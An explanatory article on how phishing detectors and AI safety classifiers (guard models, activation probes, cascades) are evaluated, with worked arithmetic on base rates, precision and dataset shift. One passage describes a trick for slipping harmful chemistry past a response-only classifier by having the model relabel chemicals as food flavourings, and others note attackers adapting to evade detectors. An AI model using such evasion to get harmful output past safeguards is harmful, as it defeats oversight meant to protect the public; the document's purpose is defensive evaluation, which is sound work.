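# Phishing Detectors in the Lab and in the Wild, and What Their Record Implies for Testing AI Safety Classifiers

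## Phishing detectors, AI safety classifiers and how each is tested

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker poses as a person or organisation the victim trusts, usually to obtain private information such as a password or card number. Attackers usually use a phishing page, a web page that imitates the site of a bank, shop or email service and sends them whatever the visitor types. Browser makers, email providers and security companies run software that tries to recognise these pages, and much of it has relied on machine learning for well over a decade.

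Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have begun to run similar detectors, called AI safety classifiers. These are models that label prompts, responses or whole exchanges with an AI system as harmful or acceptable. They provide a further line of defence because some people ask for help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and training a model to refuse does not stop all of them. Like phishing detectors, the classifiers have to pick out rare items from an enormous volume of ordinary activity, and the people behind those items are trying to evade them. Phishing detectors have a longer record, and much of it is disappointing, which raises the question of whether AI safety classifiers will repeat it.

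### How a phishing detector reaches a decision

*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) divides a phishing attack into stages. The attacker builds a fake site, often with a ready-made phishing kit that requires little technical skill. The attacker then uses messages to draw people to the site, collects what they enter and turns it into money. Email and text filters check the messages, while web-page detectors check the page, where lures from email, text messages and social media commonly lead.

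Researchers define phishing in many ways. *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection* (Panum, Hageman and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey that found 113 definitions in 536 publications. It uses the survey's synthesis, which defines phishing as a scalable act of deception that uses impersonation to obtain information from a target. Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, who built the classifier behind Google's blocklist, used a wider definition in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (2010). They counted any page that claims without permission to act for a third party in order to get visitors to do something they would do only for the real one, including downloading a program. A fake software update under a trusted company's logo is therefore phishing on the wider definition but arguably not on the narrower one, so two test sets can label it differently.

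A detector's input can be the page's address, its code, its appearance or some mixture. The address alone can reveal a lot. For example, an attacker may put a trusted name at the front of a long host name, as in mybank.login.example.com, which belongs to whoever controls example.com. The HTML code contains the page's text, forms and links. Information about the server that hosts the page also helps, but *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) omits it from its dataset of phishing and harmless pages because fetching it takes too long for a detector that must answer within a few hundred milliseconds.

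Many detectors learn directly from pages that people have labelled as phishing or harmless. Others identify the brand a page appears to represent and check whether the page is on one of that brand's domains. *Phishpedia* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this from a screenshot. One model finds the logo and the input boxes, and another turns the logo into a list of numbers and compares it with the logos of known brands. If the match is close enough, the system looks up the brand's legitimate domains, so it flags a page that shows PayPal's logo on any other domain as phishing. The system needs no phishing pages for training, but it does need a good list of brands because it cannot match a page that imitates an unlisted one.

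Most detectors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. One example is Chrome's detector, which Pourmohamad and colleagues reverse-engineered. The browser regularly downloads two models with their thresholds, one for the page's address and code and one for its appearance. When a user opens a page, the browser computes both scores. If either exceeds its threshold, Chrome shows a warning and reports the page to Google's servers. If the servers' own check confirms the verdict, the address goes on a blocklist that most mainstream browsers consult. An error at this stage can cut a legitimate site off from much of its audience, while an error in the browser alone interrupts one person's visit.

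### How an AI safety classifier reaches a decision

AI safety classifiers differ mainly in what they take as input. The most straightforward design is a guard model, a second language model that reads the first model's input or output. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, test a version that needs no training. They attach the user's request to a fixed instruction, and the guard model answers yes or no, with no score to adjust. Other developers train the guard model on labelled examples, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers.

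A safety classifier that reads only the prompt or only the response can miss an attack. For example, an attacker can tell the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the response looks innocent to anyone who has not seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this trick and counters it with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt, a batch of words at a time, as the model writes.

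A probe does without the second language model. To process text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version the score for token t is

s_t = σ(w · x_t + b)

where x_t is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has to compute x_t anyway, so the extra cost is very small. A probe can also score each token in the same pass and raise a flag in the middle of an answer, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out.

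The classifier must still combine the token scores into one score for the whole text, and the method affects what it catches. Suppose 50 consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.005, which would fall below almost any threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues test an alternative in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They compute a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and use its highest value as the final score. In this example, that value is very nearly 1. But a short run of high scores on innocent text can now also trigger the classifier.

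Developers often combine these designs in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and one that needs more examines only the uncertain cases. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, the system passes prompts with low probe scores, marks those with high scores as harmful, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Readers of a cascade's test results need to check whether a figure describes the first stage or the whole system, since a first-stage flag may only trigger further review.

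### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. For a phishing detector, "harmful" means phishing. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 99 false positives | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 9,801 true negatives | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

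The base rate is the share of all screened items that are harmful, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 90 of 189, or about 48%. The flag rate is the share of all screened items that the classifier flags: 189 of 10,000, or 1.89%.

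Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. It is 98.9% here, and a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99%.

Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false positives but tends to reduce recall too. The best threshold depends on which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the error rates on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary requests. Phishing researchers have also tended to prioritise avoiding false positives. *Know Your Phish* (2015) treats a low false-positive rate as paramount, because every false positive keeps a user from a legitimate page.

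The same paper tests its detector on roughly 100 legitimate pages for each phishing page, close to the mix in the table, and presents that ratio as representative of the real world. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, while assuming that harmful prompts make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. Training on an even split is not a problem in itself, because the developer can set the threshold afterwards on other data. But it is a mistake to measure precision on an evenly split test set and expect the same precision in use.

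### What "in the wild" can mean

A benchmark is a fixed, labelled test set that researchers have assembled. Papers on phishing often add a test "in the wild" or on "real-world" data, but these terms have at least three meanings across the papers.

Often the phrase means newly reported attacks. Security companies, banks and volunteers send suspicious addresses to shared feeds, and researchers download the pages before they disappear. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, built their real-world dataset this way, with 451,514 phishing pages from the feed of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. They gathered 2,500 harmless pages separately, as monthly snapshots of 100 popular sites. Testing on this dataset gives good evidence about recall on current attacks that somebody noticed and reported.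 It cannot give the precision a user would experience, because the dataset holds about 180 phishing pages for every harmless one. PhreshPhish improves the harmless sample by drawing many of its pages from the browsing records of more than six million users, but its phishing pages still come from feeds and the researchers still decide the ratio of phishing to harmless pages.

Other researchers run a detector on a live stream of candidate addresses. Lin and colleagues ran Phishpedia for 30 days on CertStream, a public service that announces new web domains as they receive security certificates, and checked its most confident reports by hand. Phishing is as rare in the stream as it is in reality, at least among new domains, so the share of correct reports is informative about real use. Recall is much harder to measure. Lin and colleagues found no phishing in a sample of 1,500 addresses from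 the stream, so the true rate could be anything up to about one in 500, and the sample can't be used to compute recall. The stream also doesn't show which of these sites anyone visited.

A candidate stream can also be unrepresentative. *TraceScope* (2026) reports a two-week "real world deployment" in which security analysts forwarded addresses they already found suspicious. Of the 71 usable addresses, 46 were phishing, a base rate of 65%. This is a fair test of a tool for analysts, but it would be a poor guide to performance in a browser that checks every page its user opens.

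The strictest meaning is deployment traffic, which consists of the pages users actually visit or the prompts they actually type. Web pages collected by a crawler can differ from this traffic in content as well as mix, because attackers can use cloaking to serve the phishing page to victims and something harmless, or an error, to automated visitors. In the TraceScope pilot, 18 of the 71 pages blocked standard automated browsers while working normally for people. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, give cloaking as one reason for checking pages inside the user's browser. They also report that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so a crawler that arrives an hour later may record a page that no victim saw.

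Operators can measure a classifier's flag rate on deployment traffic, and its precision too if people review a sample of the flagged items. They can do this without affecting users through shadow deployment, which means running the classifier on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Measuring recall still takes extra work because the attacks that the classifier missed are among the unflagged items. Outside researchers also seldom have access to deployment traffic, such as a browser company's page visits or an AI company's prompts.

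Tests of AI classifiers often mix these sources. Kramár and colleagues measure false positives partly on real user traffic, with personal details removed, and missed attacks on separate collections that include known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). This is a reasonable way to estimate recall, which requires only attacks, and the false-positive rate, which requires only harmless inputs. Estimating precision also requires knowing the true ratio of attacks to harmless inputs.

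### The claim under examination

*On Designing and Evaluating Phishing Webpage Detection Techniques for the Real World* (Marchal and Asokan, 2018) gave an early description of the gap between phishing detectors' reported accuracy in experiments and their effectiveness in real use. Marchal and Asokan blamed this gap for the continued rise in attacks and victims even though researchers had published a great many apparently foolproof detectors. Summarising the argument two years later, Panum and colleagues mention reported accuracies above 99.9%. Alam, Rahman and colleagues, in *SoK*, still find it unclear whether the detectors in the academic literature meet real-world requirements.

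Rising attack numbers are only indirect evidence of such a gap. Attacks can increase even when detectors are accurate, because people may not install them or because attackers may send more messages when fewer succeed. Marchal and Asokan allow for the first of these explanations, since they blame design as well as evaluation. A method built purely for accuracy can be hard to deploy or unpleasant to use.

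The argument for applying the phishing record to AI rests on two faults in testing. One is base-rate shift, where the share of harmful items differs between the test set and actual use. The other is sampling bias, where the items in the test set differ systematically from those met in use. According to this argument, these faults caused phishing detectors to do worse in use than in tests, and benchmark validation of AI safety classifiers has the same faults, so similar failures should follow.

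This account of the history could be wrong even if the gap is real. Panum and colleagues emphasize a different cause: attackers study a detector and change their pages until it no longer flags them. Even testing on a perfectly representative sample of last month's traffic, with the right base rate, would not show how vulnerable a detector is to this.

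## What changes in theory when a classifier leaves its test set

Base-rate shift can make a classifier look much worse in use than on a benchmark, even though it treats every item as it did in the test. Sampling bias can hide real weaknesses, such as attacks the classifier misses or harmless items it mistakes for attacks. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the effect of base-rate shift in advance, but the effect of sampling bias depends on what the benchmark left out.

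### Precision and the base rate

Let p be the base rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Among all screened items, true positives make up a share p · recall, and false positives make up a share (1 − p) · FPR. Precision is the true positives divided by the two together:

precision = p · recall / (p · recall + (1 − p) · FPR)

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive this from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Dalton and colleagues give the same formula for phishing. The table below applies it to a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% FPR. The last column gives the FPR needed for 90% precision at the same recall.

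| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | FPR needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 98.96% | 0.107% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 99.0% | 0.0106% |
| 0.01% | 0.94% | 99.0% | 0.00106% |

In the third row, a million items include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless items, which makes 9,990 false alarms. About one flagged item in every 11 or 12 is therefore harmful, compared with 99 in 100 for the same classifier on an evenly split benchmark.

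The pattern is easier to see in odds. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) uses the ratio of harmful to harmless items instead of p. Multiplying this ratio by recall / FPR gives the odds that a flag is right. For the classifier in the table, recall / FPR is 95, so the odds are 95 to 1 with an even split and 95 to 999 with one harmful item for every 999 harmless ones. For any classifier with an FPR above zero, precision approaches zero as harmful items become rarer.

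Solving the formula for the FPR gives the last column, where q is the precision the operator wants:

FPR = recall · p/(1 − p) · (1 − q)/q

When harm is rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate therefore requires an FPR about ten times lower to keep precision the same. Raising recall helps much less. At a base rate of 0.1% and an FPR of 1%, raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the FPR increases it to 16%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a similar example, in which a detector catches every harmful item and has an FPR of 1%. With one harmful item per hundred harmless ones, half of its detections are still wrong.

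Some benchmarks for AI safety classifiers contain far more harmful items than harmless ones, which raises precision. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tests several classifiers on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, a base rate of about 91%. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, reaches 99.3% precision, with 73.6% recall and an FPR of 4.8%. With the same recall and FPR, its precision would be about 13% in traffic with a base rate of 1%, and 1.5% at a base rate of 0.1%. Recall and FPR might differ in real traffic, since the benchmark is adversarial and ordinary harmless prompts may be easier to recognise.

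### Measuring a very small false-positive rate

Brabec and colleagues argue that a test set need not have the same base rate as the traffic. A tester can measure recall and the FPR on any mixture, then calculate precision for whatever base rate applies. Discarding harmful items to reach a realistic ratio only makes recall harder to measure. A test set of 10,000 pages with a base rate of 0.05% contains five phishing pages, so one lucky catch raises recall by 20 percentage points. Dalton and colleagues built test sets at that rate and drew 586 of them to average out the noise.

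The tester needs a great many harmless items. Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them. Its measured precision is 100% at any base rate, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate (FPR) still includes values up to about 0.38%. With 95% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, the true precision could then be as low as 20%. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service, uses the lower end of the interval for recall and the upper end for the FPR to calculate cautious precision figures at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Readers can compare these base rates with their own estimate of how common harm is.

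### Accuracy and other measures

Accuracy in the table goes up while precision collapses. The reason is that accuracy is an average of the classifier's success on the two classes, weighted by how common they are:

accuracy = p · recall + (1 − p) · (1 − FPR)

A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate (FPR) has 97% accuracy on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless items. As harmful items become rarer, the harmless ones dominate the average and accuracy approaches 99%, the share of harmless items classified correctly. If recall were 99% and the FPR 5%, accuracy would instead fall from 97% towards 95%.

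"A drop in accuracy caused by base rates" is therefore a loose description, because it doesn't specify which measure dropped. A change in the base rate may explain all of a drop in precision, but the formula shows that it can't move accuracy in the strict sense outside the range between recall and 1 − FPR. If a classifier with the rates in the table scored 97% in the lab and 85% in use, its recall must have fallen, its false positive rate must have risen, or both.

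Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also depend on the base rate. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the FPR as the threshold varies, does not. That makes it useful for comparing tests with different base rates, but it can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) plots a ROC curve and a precision-recall curve for the same scores on artificial data with a class ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the precision-recall curve shows that the classifier would be impractical for many security uses.

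Brabec and colleagues show that the base rate can change which of two classifiers scores higher. Suppose we compare the classifier in the table with a more cautious one that has 70% recall and an FPR of 0.1%. On an even split, the first has the higher F1, 0.97 against 0.82. At a base rate of 1%, the cautious one does, with 0.78 against 0.65. *Baszta* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, warns of the same reversal in practice. A broad classifier that flags many items does well on the test sets, where at least 43.7% of items are harmful, but has low precision on real user traffic, where only a few per cent are. Part of that gap may come from differing definitions. Some of the broad models also flag privacy violations, for example, and these flags can be correct under the models' own policies but count as false alarms under the Polish labels.

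### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers worked through this arithmetic long before anyone screened prompts. The standard source is *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). Intrusion detection systems search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site that writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is about 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

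Even if the system detected every intrusion, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of only about 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision would fall by eight percentage points, to about 58%. But if the FPR rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Axelsson also compared the required rate with published test results and found that several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to the target.

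The argument also depends on a less certain premise about people. Axelsson assumed that the site's one security officer would start to ignore the alarms if half of them were false. No experiments on intrusion detection supported this, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that the real threshold was, if anything, lower than 50%. The premise matters less when another classifier checks each flag before a person does. Suppose a cascade sends every flag from the classifier in the table to a second one with the same error rates, and the two make their errors independently. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision rises from 8.7% after the first stage to 90% after the second, with an overall recall of about 90%. Real cascades will usually gain less, because the second classifier is likely to misclassify many of the same items as the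 first.

Axelsson acknowledged two further simplifications, his educated guess at the base rate and his choice of ten log records as the unit of analysis. The same choice of unit arises with AI systems, where an operator can count prompts, conversations or accounts. If a classifier has an FPR of 0.1% per prompt and an innocent customer sends 1,000 prompts, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%, assuming the errors are independent. A benchmark of single prompts can't show how many innocent accounts a classifier will flag.

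### Label shift, covariate shift and concept drift

Everything so far has assumed that recall and the FPR stay the same when the classifier leaves its test set. This is true under label shift, where the base rate changes but the distribution of inputs within each class, harmful or harmless, does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. During an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before. They prove that recall and the FPR stay the same under label shift. A fixed classifier's decisions depend only on the input, so if the inputs within a class have the same distribution as before, the decisions do too. The same reasoning holds at every threshold, so the ROC curve also stays the same.

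Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the right label for each input stays the same. For example, a chatbot that mainly served programmers may become popular with nurses, who ask more questions about dangerous doses. The right label for each of those questions is the same as before, but the classifier may be worse at judging them. Recall, the FPR and the ROC curve can all move in either direction.

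With concept drift, the inputs may stay the same while the right answers change. Suppose a developer widens its policy so that 20 items once counted as harmless now count as harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the classifier caught 90 of 100 harmful ones. If it flags only 2 of the 20 additions, its recall drops from 90% to about 77% (92 of 120), even though its decisions haven't changed. Its precision rises slightly, because two former false alarms now count as correct. Switching to Whittaker and colleagues' wider definition of phishing could have a similar effect.

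Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that researchers should not assume that a real-world change in the base rate leaves the makeup of each class unchanged. In one of their examples, a golfer plays only when the day is both free and pleasant. A spell of good weather increases the share of playing days, but it also changes the non-playing days, more of which are now pleasant but busy. A classifier that relies heavily on the weather will then mistake non-playing days for playing days more often.

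Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that Webb and Ting's objection applies mainly where the inputs cause the label, as weather affects whether people play golf. In medicine the label causes the inputs, since an infection produces symptoms, and an epidemic adds patients with much the same symptoms as earlier ones. But they conceded that their own field, mobile-phone fraud, is more complicated. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and fraudsters may have their own subgroups. If some subgroups grow faster than others, recall and the FPR can still change.

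The direction of cause is also less clear than this exchange suggests. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use credit-card fraud as a typical case where the inputs determine the label, while Fawcett and Flach treat phone fraud as a case where the label determines the inputs. Harmful prompts are just as hard to place. A user's bad intention causes the wording, but an annotator applying a written policy decides the label from that wording. It is more useful to ask whether the mix of examples within each class has changed. In phishing it often will, because a new phishing kit that becomes popular raises the base rate and makes one kind of page a larger part of all phishing.

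An operator who assumes pure label shift can estimate the base rate without labelling any traffic. Lipton and colleagues give a general method, which for two classes comes down to

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

If the classifier in the table flags 1.094% of the traffic, the formula gives a base rate of 0.1%. The formula works well when harm is common, but when harm is rare, a small error in the FPR can greatly change the estimate. If the true FPR in traffic is 0.9% instead of 1%, the same flag rate implies a base rate of about 0.2%. If it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. When harm is this rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small change in the harmless traffic can look like a large change in the number of attacks.

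### Easy and hard items

Sampling bias describes how a test set came to differ from the traffic, while the three kinds of shift describe the difference itself. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make this distinction and show that the kind of shift depends on how the sample was selected. If researchers take fair samples of phishing pages and harmless pages but choose the ratio themselves, they create only label shift, which the precision formula corrects for. If some kinds of page are more likely than others to enter the sample, such as attacks that somebody noticed and reported, the researchers may also create covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues compare this with surveys that over-represent people who are easy to reach, such as students at the researcher's own university.

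The subgroups in Fawcett and Flach's phone example show how this changes the measured rates. Divide the harmless items into kinds, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the share of each kind. The overall FPR is then a weighted average:

FPR = w₁ · FPR₁ + w₂ · FPR₂ + …

Imagine a phishing detector that wrongly flags 0.05% of easy harmless pages, such as the home pages of well-known companies, and 3% of hard ones, such as the login page of a small business that uses another company's payment system. A test set made only of easy pages reports an FPR of 0.05%. In traffic that is 10% hard pages, the FPR is

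0.9 · 0.05% + 0.1 · 3% = 0.345%

This false-positive rate is about seven times the reported one, and the hard pages, a tenth of the harmless traffic, cause 87% of the false alarms. With 95% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, precision falls from 66% to 22%, even though the detector treats each kind of page as it did before. A test set that draws its harmless pages from popular sites, like the 100 that Ji and colleagues used, risks understating false alarms in this way.

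The bias can also run the other way. To test whether a classifier flags too many harmless prompts, developers of AI safety classifiers often collect harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. If half of the harmless items in a test set are hard ones, with the same two error rates as before, the measured FPR is 1.525%, more than four times the 0.345% that users would experience. Such a test set is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing classifiers on difficult cases, but using its FPR in the precision formula would predict far too many false alarms.

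Recall is also an average over kinds of attack, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector catches 98% of pages made with familiar phishing kits and 50% of all other phishing pages. If familiar kits account for 95% of the phishing pages in the test set, measured recall is 95.6%. If they account for 60% of the phishing pages in real traffic, recall there is 78.8%. A test set made up mainly of unusual attacks would instead understate recall in real traffic.

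Dalton and colleagues deliberately changed these weights when they built their benchmarks. They removed some of the phishing pages that a trained classifier had recognised with high confidence. They also dropped pages that closely resembled others in the test set, so a phishing kit that produced hundreds of nearly identical pages counts for much less than it would in traffic. Both steps make the benchmarks a stricter test of whether a detector copes with variety, but they also mean that recall on the benchmarks does not estimate the share of actual phishing pages the detector would stop.

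A test can represent one class realistically but not the other. Axelsson describes Lincoln Labs' evaluation of intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. On attacks the systems had not seen before, detection rates fell sharply, but false-alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic. The data needed to check this were not available. If the suspicion was right, the evaluation revealed a loss of recall but was unlikely to reveal a rise in false alarms.

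A weighted average can only predict performance if the tester knows the kinds of item, their shares in traffic and the error rate for each. A sample of traffic supplies all three for harmless items. They are much harder to learn for attacks, and attackers deliberately change the shares by producing more of whatever gets through. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift, including changes to several things at once, a case they considered impossible to solve at the time.

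### What a new threshold can repair

Moving the threshold is the easiest response to a disappointing result because it needs no retraining. After a pure label shift it can restore precision, but it may greatly reduce recall. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful items follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 95% recall and 1% FPR of the earlier table. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until recall falls to about 80%. At a base rate of 0.1%, recall falls to about 55%, and at 0.01% to about 30%. Other classifiers will follow different curves, but raising precision this way will lower recall unless the scores separate the classes almost perfectly.

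When the traffic contains more hard items than the test set, the ROC curve is worse. A new threshold can restore either the old FPR or the old recall, but generally not both. After concept drift, a new threshold may help very little, because the classifier has learned to give low scores to items that now count as harmful. Correcting this requires new labels and usually retraining.

Choosing the threshold can also introduce error. Arp and colleagues list this among ten common pitfalls in security research, and each of the 30 leading papers they examined had at least three. If researchers use their test data to pick the best point on a ROC curve, an operator may be unable to reproduce that performance on more varied traffic. A threshold that gave an FPR of 0.1% in the lab might give 0.5% in use, and the operator would then have to raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

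The table shows what to expect from each cause alone. In practice, several causes can act together, and their effects on precision can add up or partly cancel.

| Cause | Measure affected | Direction in use, compared with the test | Can a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items are rarer, but each class keeps its character (label shift) | Precision, F1 and average precision | Down. Recall, FPR and the ROC curve stay fixed, and accuracy moves towards 1 − FPR | Precision yes, at the cost of recall |
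| Traffic has more hard harmless items than the test set | FPR and precision | FPR up, precision down | Partly: a higher threshold reduces false alarms but also recall |
| Traffic has fewer hard harmless items than the test set | FPR and precision | FPR down, precision up | No repair needed; a lower threshold could turn the gain into higher recall |
| Traffic has more hard attacks than the test set | Recall, and precision to a lesser extent | Down | Partly: a lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms |
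| Traffic has fewer hard attacks than the test set | Recall, and precision to a lesser extent | Up | No repair needed |
| The definition of harm widens (concept drift) | Recall | Usually down; precision may rise | Rarely: the classifier needs new labels and usually retraining |
| The definition of harm narrows (concept drift) | FPR and precision | FPR usually up, precision down | Rarely, for the same reason |
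| Attackers change their methods to avoid the classifier | Recall | Down, possibly again after each repair | At best for a time |

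## Controlled tests and audits of phishing detectors

Dalton and colleagues tested four detectors on their dataset, PhreshPhish, at phishing base rates from 24% down to 0.05%, using the same harmless pages each time. This makes the test close to a controlled experiment on base-rate shift. Every detector did well at 24% and badly at 0.05%, and the figures are detailed enough to calculate how much of the drop follows mathematically from the lower base rate.

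### Four detectors at six base rates

The dataset covers July 2024 to December 2025. The phishing addresses came from feeds run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, the security company Netcraft, and PhishTank, which relies on volunteers. The harmless addresses came mostly from browsing records, with some from Google searches for brands that phishers often imitate. Computers running ordinary Chrome browsers opened each phishing address within minutes of the report and varied their network addresses to get past cloaking. After cleaning, the dataset held about 617,000 pages, of which 250,000 were phishing.

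Dalton and colleagues trained the detectors on the earlier 70% of pages and kept the later 30% for testing, so that no detector trained on pages newer than the ones it was tested on. Because a phishing kit can stay in use for months, the later pages can still include copies of earlier ones, so the researchers dropped any test page that closely resembled a training page. They then made the test set harder and more varied, which reduced its base rate from 46% to 24%.

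To reach lower base rates, they kept all the harmless pages and added small random samples of the phishing pages. This produced 975 benchmark sets: 586 at a base rate of 0.05%, 296 at 0.1%, 59 at 0.5%, 29 at 1% and 5 at 5%. Since the phishing pages are random draws from one pool, the sets differ systematically only in their base rate (label shift).

The first two detectors, a linear model and a small neural network, use short character sequences from the page's address and code. The third, GTE, is a pretrained language model that Dalton and colleagues trained further on their own pages. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a large language model from Google that received instructions but no training examples. In each cell below, the first figure is average precision and the second is precision at 90% recall.

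| Base rate | Linear model | Small network | GTE | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.955 / 0.896 | 0.961 / 0.905 | 0.978 / 0.975 | 0.922 / 0.935 |
| 5% | 0.861 / 0.595 | 0.864 / 0.614 | 0.938 / 0.858 | 0.838 / 0.786 |
| 1% | 0.684 / 0.219 | 0.681 / 0.234 | 0.876 / 0.543 | 0.625 / 0.415 |
| 0.5% | 0.583 / 0.122 | 0.580 / 0.132 | 0.835 / 0.374 | 0.484 / 0.261 |
| 0.1% | 0.319 / 0.030 | 0.337 / 0.032 | 0.688 / 0.156 | 0.178 / 0.072 |
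| 0.05% | 0.223 / 0.015 | 0.251 / 0.016 | 0.605 / 0.089 | 0.100 / 0.039 |

If GTE were set to catch 90% of phishing pages, about 9 in 100 of its warnings would be correct at a base rate of 0.05%, and more than 97 in 100 at a base rate of 24%.

The precision formula, solved for the false-positive rate (FPR), shows whether the detectors themselves got worse. For GTE at a base rate of 24%, the calculation is 0.9 · (0.24/0.76) · (0.0254/0.9746), which is 0.74%. The same calculation for the other cells gives these rates:

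| Base rate | Linear model | Small network | GTE | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 0.74% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.79% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.77% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.76% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.49% | 1.2% |
| 0.05% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.46% | 1.1% |

GTE's precision falls by a factor of eleven, but its FPR does not rise. If the FPR had stayed at exactly 0.74%, precision at the lowest base rate would have been 5.7%, below the measured 8.9%. The lower base rate therefore explains the whole fall. The apparent improvement at the two lowest rates is probably a side effect of averaging. When a set contains few phishing pages, the threshold needed for 90% recall varies widely between sets, and sets with favorable thresholds raise average precision more than sets with unfavorable ones lower it.

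GTE would be more useful at a higher threshold. At one such threshold, it has 80.3% recall and 99.6% precision on the 24% benchmark, which implies an FPR of about 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.05%, its precision would then be about 28%. Lowering recall by ten percentage points would therefore roughly triple the share of warnings that are correct. GTE's average precision is still 0.605 at the lowest base rate partly because that measure includes lower levels of recall, where GTE makes few false alarms.

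The ranking of the detectors depends more on the measure than on the base rate. GTE comes first on both measures at every base rate. Gemini comes last on average precision throughout, but second on precision at 90% recall, probably because it gives some harmless pages its highest scores. Those errors lower precision most when an operator flags only the top-scoring pages. The linear model and the small network swap places on average precision at 0.5% and 1%, but the differences are smaller than the margin of error. The comparison may also favour Gemini slightly, because Dalton and colleagues removed some phishing pages that were easy for the other three detectors.

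A high base rate can also make a large difference between detectors look small. At a base rate of 24%, GTE's precision of 97.5% looks only moderately better than the small network's 90.5%, but at 0.05%, a warning from GTE is more than five times as likely to be right as one from the network. GTE's FPR is about a quarter of the network's, or less, at every base rate.

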